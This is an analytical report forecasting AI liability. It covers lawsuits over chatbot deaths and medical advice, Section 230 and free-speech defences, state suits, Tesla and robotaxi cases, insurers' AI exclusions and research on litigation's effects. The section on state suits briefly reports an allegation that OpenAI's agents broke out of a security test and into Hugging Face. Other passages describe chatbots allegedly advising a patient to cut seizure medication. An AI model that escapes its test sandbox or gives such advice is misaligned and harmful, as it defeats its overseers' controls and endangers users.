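People have also begun suing over medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, citing a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for reducing her seizure medication. They accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation should be easier to prove in her case than in a suicide, because a neurologist can explain what happens when a patient cuts back too fast. An order limiting what ChatGPT tells people about medicines would also protect adults.

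The number of death suits is still far below the 500 in the question for 2031. Stan counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI in June 2026. If five in eight concerned a death, as in the first group, about 13 death suits were filed in the ten months after the Raines sued. Reaching 500 by the end of 2031 would take nearly 90 a year, more than five times that pace. Suits against other companies would raise the count, and so would a large verdict.

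### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 covers what other people post, so it fits poorly with chatbots, which compose their own answers. A developer could still argue that the answers derive from other people's writing and the user's prompts. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, so Stan's statement that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots goes further than the Garcia ruling.

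In the closest decision, Bouck v. Meta (March 2026), a federal judge in California declined at an early stage to apply Section 230 to advertisements that Meta's own AI tools had helped produce. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who advise companies at the law firm Katten, warn that platforms may lose the protection for such material if other courts agree. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, sees no general retreat from Section 230 and says plaintiffs have learned to frame their claims to avoid it. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot's words hardly need to do this, because no third party wrote them.

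Free speech is the more serious defence. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what its characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI system.

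Critics reply that if chatbot output is not speech, the government could dictate what chatbots say about politics or marriage. A free-speech advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* compares the question to the Supreme Court's 2011 decision protecting violent video games. The objection is strong, and an appeals court may well accept it. That would most weaken claims about what a chatbot told someone. Claims about missing age checks would probably survive, because a company can check ages without changing the chatbot's output.

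### Causation and misuse

Defendants in suicide cases can nearly always point to other causes. Setzer had been diagnosed with anxiety, and OpenAI says that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. California plaintiffs may only have to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, the test that K.G.M. met. Causation is harder to prove when the user injures someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

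OpenAI also blames users. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it argued that their son had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Warnings helped the company in the Georgia defamation case, where the judge also treated its efforts to reduce false statements as evidence that it had not been negligent. But a warning about factual errors does little to alert users to the risk of emotional dependence, and a judge may expect less caution from a child than from an adult checking a fact.

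Defamation law is still unsettled. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over Google's AI go ahead. She left open his claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, an allegation he says came from the chatbot.

### What the states add

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The eight states that sued on 14 October make a simpler argument. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told parents and the public that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

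An attorney general who sues for deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives little protection to false commercial claims. The nine cases are also in nine different state courts, so OpenAI could win several and still face a trial.

These advantages make a consent judgment like Meta's the most likely source of required changes to ChatGPT. But the families deserve more of the credit than in the Meta case, because Garcia sued over a chatbot almost 20 months before Florida did.

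California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns a different kind of harm, a cyberattack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Iowa's complaint includes a similar claim. A court order in either case would probably restrict how OpenAI tests its agents, and such a restriction would seldom count as a change to a consequential use.

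Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their private suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the technology. The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, though California's highest court has let organisations count staff time spent fighting the practice they are challenging. Even if the nonprofits meet that requirement, they must persuade a judge to halt five companies' research over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. They are very unlikely to get the order they want, but the suit could reveal internal documents if it reaches discovery.

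### Which came first

Companies changed their chatbots for minors several times while these suits were pending. All the changes below came before the main count starts in 2027, so they serve only to test the coding rule.

| Date | Change | What came before it | Credit under the coding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces reminders after an hour's use and stricter settings for minors | Garcia's suit, the same week | None of these |
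| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls | A suit by Texas families, the same week | None of these |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines' suit, a month earlier | None of these |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Suits, a federal inquiry, a California statute and press reports | Half to rules without a suit, half to none of these |
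| January 2026 | ChatGPT starts to estimate users' ages | The Raines' suit and a Senate hearing | None of these |
| November 2026 | Google turns AI tools off by default for school accounts | Criticism from parents and schools, and a suit the same week | None of these |

A lawsuit came first in at least five of the six cases, but none is credited to private suits because the companies did not name them as the reason. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The California statute can't fully explain that decision, since it required warnings and safeguards for minors but did not ban minors from chatting.

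Timing alone is weak evidence that lawsuits caused these changes. OpenAI said that some of its work on safeguards was already under way when the Raines sued. News coverage also came at the same time as the complaints, and a company may fear bad publicity more than damages. The cause is even harder to determine in Google's case. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a 13-year-old in North Carolina who exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini, many about suicide, on a school laptop. Her parents sued the same week that Google changed the default, but schools and parents had already been complaining.

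The suits nevertheless added to the other pressures. Garcia (2025) attached filings from her case to her testimony before the Senate in September 2025. The Center for Humane Technology attributes that year's chatbot bills in seven states partly to the Character.AI cases. It has an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports the claim. Without the suits, legislators would have had fewer documented cases and no grieving parents who could cite court records.

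A private plaintiff has also obtained a very narrow court order against an AI company. In April 2026 a woman alleged that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that within about a week of her complaint, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. The order did not change ChatGPT for anyone else.

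### Tesla and the driver who looked away

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to find his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla had won its first two jury trials over Autopilot, in California in 2023, and it turned down an offer to settle this case for $60 million. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's carelessness cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not directly reduce the punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the total. Chatbot companies that blame their users also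 risk large punitive damages if a jury finds that they ignored a known danger.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Uthmeier, who had sued OpenAI five weeks earlier, asked the appeals court in July 2026 to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would still leave Tesla owing about $172 million. The attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Attorneys general can oppose private plaintiffs as well as work alongside them. The judgment is too old to resolve the 2031 question about a $100 million payment, but a new settlement of that size in the same case would resolve it.

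A driver's conduct can defeat a claim. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Buyers who say that Tesla oversold its "self-driving" features don't have to prove a crash. Judges have certified classes of these buyers. In August 2026 Tesla asked an appeals court to decertify a class, arguing that nothing shows every member saw the claims on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

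The Miami verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles suits, since the company settled two other fatal-crash cases within weeks. Regulators have done more than private suits to change the cars. In December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In early 2026 it stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing to avoid having its licence to sell cars there suspended. Under the coding rule, neither change counts as an effect of private suits.

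### Robotaxis

A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, and its operator holds detailed recordings of every crash. Operators therefore have good reason to settle serious claims early and privately. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with her family in less than two weeks. Passengers have usually accepted an arbitration clause in the app, but pedestrians and people in other cars have not, so they can sue.

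There may also be fewer claims to settle. A study of 25.3 million miles driven by driverless cars from Waymo, the largest American operator, found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo wrote the study with the insurer Swiss Re, and two claims are too few for a precise rate, but even several times as many would be well below the human figure.

A regulator, rather than a lawsuit, prompted the best-known withdrawal of a robotaxi service. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked down, and dragged her about 20 feet. About three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had withheld information about the crash. The woman's settlement, reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million, became public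 the following May, months after the cars had come off the state's roads.

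## Reading what insurers do

Companies have kept most settlements over chatbots and crashes secret, but the insurers that pay part of them know the amounts. Insurers also have to estimate future claims, because they set their prices before the claims arrive and lose money if those prices are too low. Their prices and refusals to insure are therefore a useful forecast of what companies will pay to resolve claims over AI, but not of whether companies will change their software.

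An insurer may cover small employers that use the same hiring software as the company that rejected Ruth Keller. If it expects one in 200 of them to face a claim each year, at the $160,000 average that Hiscox reported, its expected cost is $800 per policy. If it comes to expect one in 50, the expected cost rises to $3,200, and the employers will notice the higher premiums long before a court rules on the software.

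An insurer can also refuse to cover an AI tool. Landlords, lenders and large customers often require a business to carry liability insurance, so a small company may have to give up a tool it can't insure. Carlton Fields found that insurance pays little of what large companies spend on defending class actions, so these companies depend on insurers much less.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

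Until recently, most business policies neither explicitly covered AI risks nor excluded them. If a chatbot's bad advice injured a customer, a general liability policy might pay because nothing in it excluded the claim. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the situation twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced.

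The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording used in most American general liability policies. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers three optional exclusions.

| Form | Attaches to | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability policies | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
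| CG 40 48 | General liability policies | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a Big "I" guide for insurance agents, all three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, by the law firm Shumaker, explains that under this wording AI doesn't have to be the only cause of the loss. A builder who used a chatbot for one estimate could lose cover for a claim on an otherwise conventional job.

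The standard forms matter more for chatbot injuries than for Keller's claim. Employers usually insure against discrimination claims through a separate employment practices policy, which these forms don't affect. Software that only scores applicants may not count as generative either, although an insurer could argue that a score is a "response".

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, it removes coverage for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, a company's statements about AI, and breaches of AI laws. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the exclusion defines AI so broadly that a company may not know which of its programs qualify. The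 law firms Lathrop GPM and Fenwick report in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that similar exclusions have reached employment practices policies. If these spread, many employers would have to pay for a case like Keller's themselves.

### Filing a form and using it

Most American insurers have to file a new policy form with state regulators before using it, and the filings are public. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no state-level records of generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

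The headline of a later article by the same reporter, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), presents the second figure as a number of policies, but the figure counts filings. If each record is one insurer filing one form in one state, 16 insurers filing all three forms in 49 states would produce about 2,350 records, even if none of them had attached an exclusion to a policy.

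Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings in the first months of 2026, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises data from the research company Insuraviews. State regulators had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably pending or could take effect without a formal decision, as many states allow. Regulators who rejected filings mostly objected to vague definitions or overly broad wording. The article warns agents that insurers often file a form to keep it in reserve, then use it only for riskier customers.

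Nobody has published a count of the 2026 renewals that included an AI exclusion. Before the exclusion forms became available, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Verisk's head of liability, who helped write the forms, later told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In September 2026 Rosanes reported, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers were still silent on AI. Insurers have almost certainly adopted the forms more slowly than the co-founder predicted.

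### Policies that do cover AI

Several companies sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Armilla, working with the Lloyd's insurance market in London, and the reinsurer Munich Re were early sellers, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Testudo covers injuries, defamation, data leaks and financial losses caused by generative AI, but only for companies that use other firms' systems. It does not insure developers, saying their technology policies already cover them.

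Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering a claim like Keller's. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 it will insure small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, and that it will cover claims of algorithmic discrimination and bodily injury. It may also pay for regulatory proceedings and some fines, so its price will reflect public enforcement as well as private suits, and a forecaster can't easily separate the two.

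*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will sell its AI liability cover on a "non-admitted" basis. State regulators don't review the wording and prices of non-admitted policies in the usual way, and state guarantee funds generally don't pay claims if the insurer fails. According to Trades Coverage, as of August 2026 no admitted insurer offered a replacement for the cover that the standard exclusions remove.

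Sellers rarely publish their limits and prices. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP helps insurers assess AI risk, says specialist policies are usually narrow and their limits can be low for the risk involved (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Requirements also vary. Testudo promised not to impose long audits. Other insurers base their terms on technical tests or certification, and the start-up Harbor plans to monitor its clients' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

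### The first coverage disputes

No leading case had tested an AI exclusion by July 2026. In February an insurer sued to drop a $1.5 million defence because its customer had allegedly flooded the defence lawyers with AI-written emails (Romero, *Insurer sues to drop $1.5 million defense over AI-generated email flood*). That dispute is about the customer's duty to cooperate and has no bearing on what AI policies cover.

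The social media cases are more relevant. General liability policies normally pay only for accidents. When Meta asked its insurers to defend it, a court held that harm from deliberate design choices was not an accident. Barnes & Thornburg criticise that ruling in *Insurance coverage for emerging AI and social media liabilities*. Google and the insurer AIG are disputing cover for thousands of similar suits. A Delaware court has paused AIG's case in favour of one that Google filed in California 16 days earlier (Santiago, 2026, *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*).

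Plaintiffs in chatbot cases blame the product's design to get around Section 230 and free-speech defences. If other courts follow the Meta ruling, that argument could leave the developer without insurance. This would matter little in a suit against Google, but a plaintiff who sues a start-up might find there is no money to collect.

### Large losses or unknown ones

Insurers may be excluding AI because they expect to lose a lot of money on it, or because they can't tell how much they would lose. The filings are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 25% chance that insurers expect heavy losses. Suppose also that insurers would file exclusions with 90% probability if they expected heavy losses, and with 75% probability if they couldn't price the risk. The filings should then raise the forecaster's estimate only from 25% to 29%.

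Claims data support the second explanation. In October 2026, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). He was arguing against broad exclusions, which make a broker's job harder, but Marsh handles enough claims to know. In a survey by Gallagher, another broker, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses (Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). This is consistent with Doyle's account, because a professional with hundreds of customers would answer yes if just one had a small loss.

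Insurers can fear AI even if they expect average losses to be small. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. But if all the customers use the same model, and any fault in it leads to a claim on every policy, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its expected losses are still $10 million a year, but one bad year could bankrupt it.

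The types of policies to which insurers have added AI exclusions suggest that they are worried about very large claims. About 40% of the AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a claim has used up the cover beneath them. An insurer worried about many small claims would start with the primary policies. The exclusions are weak evidence that AI suits will be common, and slightly better evidence that insurers consider a very large payment possible.

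### What followed earlier exclusions

In 1970, insurers began to exclude pollution from general liability policies unless the release was "sudden and accidental". In 1980, Congress made companies pay to clean up old waste sites, and companies and insurers then argued for years about whether a slow leak could be sudden. Insurers adopted a nearly total exclusion in 1986. Courts narrowed both versions. In 1993, New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the older wording as written because insurers had misled regulators about its effect when seeking approval. In 1997, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the newer wording did not apply to fumes from a faulty furnace. Judges may similarly narrow exclusions for claims "arising out of" generative AI.

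Legislation also followed the pollution exclusions. From 1988, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove that they could pay for a leak, and many states set up funds because private insurance was scarce. Owners closed more than a million tanks over the following decades, though the same rules also required expensive upgrades, which may explain some of the closures.

Employment claims led to a specialist market instead. General liability insurers began to exclude these claims in the late 1980s, specialist policies appeared around 1990, and the 1991 Civil Rights Act gave employers a strong reason to buy one. Insurers were already selling separate cover for cyberattacks when ISO added its exclusions. After the September 11 attacks cost them more than $40 billion, insurers restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share the losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers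 face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites this precedent.

The fingerprint suits in Illinois are a closer precedent. In 2021 the state's highest court ruled that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon under an ordinary policy that didn't mention biometric data. Insurers then added exclusions for biometric data. Even so, the suits continued to multiply, and most employers kept their scanners.

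In these cases, companies gave up an activity on a large scale only when the law required them to prove they could pay for the harm. California requires companies that test driverless cars there to show $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, but an employer needs no such proof to use hiring software. A specialist insurance market is therefore the most likely outcome for AI, and few deployers will stop using AI merely because a policy excludes it. Among contractors, whose policies are a main target of the new exclusions, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier.

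### Whether insurers make companies safer

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can control risk better than regulators or courts. An insurer sees claims from thousands of companies, so it can learn which precautions work, charge careless customers more and refuse the worst. Competition gives it a reason to do this well, because an insurer that judges risk badly will lose money or customers.

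In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers do much to reduce the risks they cover. They argue that insurers can often profit by pricing a risk without reducing it. If an insurer pays for safety research, rivals can copy the advice, and customers who switch insurers can keep the benefit. Inspections are expensive, and insurers have little data on rare disasters.

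The history of cyber insurance partly supports each side. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But insurers had been selling cyber cover for about two decades by then, and the requirement came only after the losses. Insurers don't yet know what to require for AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cybersecurity precautions would not have helped in 329 of them. Her company sells a remedy for this gap, but the finding is plausible because a password check can't reveal whether a hiring score is biased.

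Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument is strongest where claims are frequent and easy to compare. That is true of driving, where Swiss Re could compare Waymo's cars with millions of human drivers. The argument is weaker for hiring because few applicants sue, so insurers will probably ask employers for a written AI policy and human review of rejections long before they can tell a fair tool from a biased one.

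If an insurer forces a company to drop an AI tool, the coders for the 2036 question will usually record the change as "none of these". Insurance could therefore spread the effect of lawsuits widely without adding much to the share of changes that coders attribute to lawsuits.

### Insurance data that would change the forecast

State regulators could supply the most useful figures. Since 2015 they have collected premiums and claims for cyber insurance in a separate annual report, and they could do the same for AI. The table shows how far different findings should move a forecast that starts at 30%. The sizes of these shifts are judgements. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the answer will be Yes than if it will be No.

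| Finding | Question affected | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of general liability renewals exclude generative AI | Main constraint, 2036 | 1.1 | 32% |
| Insurers require independent bias tests for hiring software | Main constraint, 2036 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Specialist cover halves in price by 2029, at the same limits | Main constraint, 2036 | 0.7 | 23% |
| Paid AI claims on employment practices policies double in two years | Required changes, 2036 | 1.5 | 39% |
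| A company or insurer sets aside $100 million for one private suit over a consequential AI use | Large payment, 2031 | 3 | 56% |

Independent bias tests would lower the first forecast because they would lead to changes that the coders also record as "none of these". A fall in the price of cover, unless caused by competition alone, would suggest that insurers had seen the claims and found them manageable. The filings published so far deserve less weight than any finding in the table and should move a 30% forecast by about one point.

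## Whether being sued changes what companies do

Insurers' prices give a rough idea of what AI lawsuits may cost, but the forecast also depends on whether companies that expect those costs will change their AI. Research on medical devices, cars, hospitals and employers shows that lawsuits have made some products safer and pushed some suppliers out of a market, but that the largest payments have often changed very little.

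### When the threat of a suit should work

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways to control a dangerous activity. Victims can sue after an accident, or a regulator can set rules in advance. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the better choice depends on four things:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
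- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it might escape being sued;
- how much each system costs to run.

Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when the company knows more than the regulator about preventing harm, because the company can look for the cheapest way to do it, while a poorly informed regulator may require the wrong precautions. Lawsuits deter much less if the company can't pay or victims don't sue. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is smallest. If victims sue and win with probability q, and the company has assets of y, a company that cares only about money will minimise x + q·p(x)·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This leaves out the cost of defending suits, which adds to the pressure to take precautions.

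For example, a hiring-software vendor could spend $2 million on a fix that would save applicants $10 million in lost pay. If applicants recover only 1% of their losses, the fix saves the vendor $100,000 in damages, so fear of damages won't persuade it to act.

The table applies Shavell's four factors to three uses of AI.

| Factor | Hiring software | Chatbot | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
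| Knowledge of the risk | Vendor knows more, if it tests for bias | Developer knows more, since it holds the conversations | Developer knows more, but nobody knows the odds |
| Ability to pay | Good for large vendors | Good for large developers, poor for start-ups | Very poor |
| Chance of escaping suit | High, since few applicants know what rejected them | Low after a death, higher after lesser harm | High if the cause is hard to trace |
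| Cost of lawsuits | High unless applicants can sue as a group | High, since each family must prove its own case | None until the disaster happens |

Lawsuits are best suited to chatbot deaths. In hiring, the vendor's knowledge favours lawsuits, but Ruth Keller's difficulty in finding out why she lost the job favours regulation. A rule requiring employers to tell applicants about the software would help lawsuits work, so the two approaches can be combined. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that it is generally best for society to use both, because regulators lack knowledge and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they do. His argument is about what lawmakers should choose, so it is only weak evidence about what they will choose.

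A catastrophe would cause far more damage than a developer could pay for. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer at most $50 million a year.

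Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to narrow this gap. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In the example, if one disaster happened for every 1,000 near misses, a court would add $10 billion in damages for each near miss, an amount the developer could pay. Weil would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable without proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance.

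The proposal addresses the problem of companies too small to pay for a disaster, but judges would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. At that ratio, a near miss that did $50 million of damage would support about $450 million in punitive damages, far short of $10 billion. Without new legislation, the proposal is unlikely to affect many cases by 2036.

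### Suppliers that left and products that improved

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the suppliers of silicone. Galasso and Luo document that in January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, and changed its supply policy.

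*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied what this did to other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. It compared patents for implants, leaving out jaw and breast implants, with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. That difference suggests that lost supplies mattered more than patients' fear of implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that did not design or make the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

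The suits over two products therefore held back innovation in many others. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from safer devices.

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to thousands of businesses is in a similar position to DuPont. If hiring brings in 1% of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it can forbid customers to use the model for hiring and lose little revenue. A specialist hiring vendor would have to close to do the same. Private suits may therefore lead general suppliers to withdraw from uses like hiring sooner than they lead the vendors that plaintiffs actually sue to redesign their products. Under the coding rule, such a ban would count if the supplier cited the suits.

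Suits against the makers themselves have had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was facing a large group of coordinated suits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications for other types did not fall, and applications for the disputed type recovered soon after the litigation ended.

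The devices that companies introduced during and after the suits were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. This is the best evidence here that private suits can improve a product as well as delay it. The delay can be long, since the litigation lasted about seven years on average. Defence lawyers also advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If AI companies follow the same advice, some changes prompted by suits filed after 2029 will come too late for the 2036 count. But software is much easier to change than a hip joint, and Character.AI announced changes for minors within days of being sued.

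Galasso and Luo also found that public information about injuries affected how likely companies were to be sued. For two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration kept injury reports for about 100 types of medical device in a database closed to the public. The finding supports the explanation that there have been few hiring suits because no public record shows whom the software rejected.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that the prospect of suits can encourage research. Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, average liability costs were associated with 15% more research and development relative to company size. The relationship turned negative only where these costs were very high. Their data compare different companies at one time, so companies with inventive and risky products may have both more research and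 higher insurance bills. But Galasso and Luo found something similar using a different design. Medical device patenting fell in states that made it harder to sue doctors, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy safer devices.

Very large liability costs drove suppliers out of the market in the implant case. In Viscusi and Moore's data, moderate liability costs were associated with more research and very large ones with less. Most AI companies have so far faced moderate costs. A verdict that threatened a company's survival could reduce its research, even if a steady flow of ordinary suits would increase it.

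### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Lawsuits can also make people more cautious without improving safety. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences and the closure of some base hospitals to estimate how the threat of a suit affects care.

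NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) draws on records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Hospital inpatients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. There was no evidence from death or readmission rates that they fared worse.

If the extra tests didn't help patients, they were a cost of litigation with no gain in safety. Frakes and Gruber call the 5% estimate "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the effect may differ elsewhere. An employer that commissions a bias audit only to have something to show a judge would be acting defensively in a similar way, and the audit could cost a lot and leave the software unchanged.

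### Employers after discrimination suits

Discrimination suits are the closest precedent for Keller's case. Sheryl Skaggs and other researchers have found that such suits can increase workforce diversity, sometimes at other employers in the same industry too. In *Under the Radar*, Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) suspected that suits had this effect only at large companies, which most earlier studies had examined.

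One study followed 632 companies that settled or lost EEOC lawsuits, using annual workforce reports from 1987 to 2012. It compared each workplace before and after the suit, allowing for national trends. In the largest quarter of companies, with more than about 18,000 employees, every non-white group gained a larger share of management jobs, but white women did not. The gains were clearest at headquarters.

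In the smallest quarter of companies, with about 700 employees or fewer, white men's share of management rose, while the shares of Black men, Hispanic women and Asian American women fell. The companies in between showed no significant change. Among professionals, such as engineers and accountants, the shares followed no consistent pattern at companies of any size.

Knight and colleagues attribute the difference to visibility. Investors, reporters and regulators watch large companies, so executives want to show that they have responded. Managers at smaller companies often treat the person who complained as the problem, and some retaliate. If AI suits follow this pattern, Keller's insurer is more likely to change its hiring than are the small businesses that use the same software. If the vendor changed the software, the change would reach both the insurer and the small businesses.

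All of these were public suits, and private plaintiffs may not get the same results. The EEOC chose its cases partly for their likely influence, and about 80% ended in consent judgments. The data also record who held management jobs, not whether the company treated applicants fairly.

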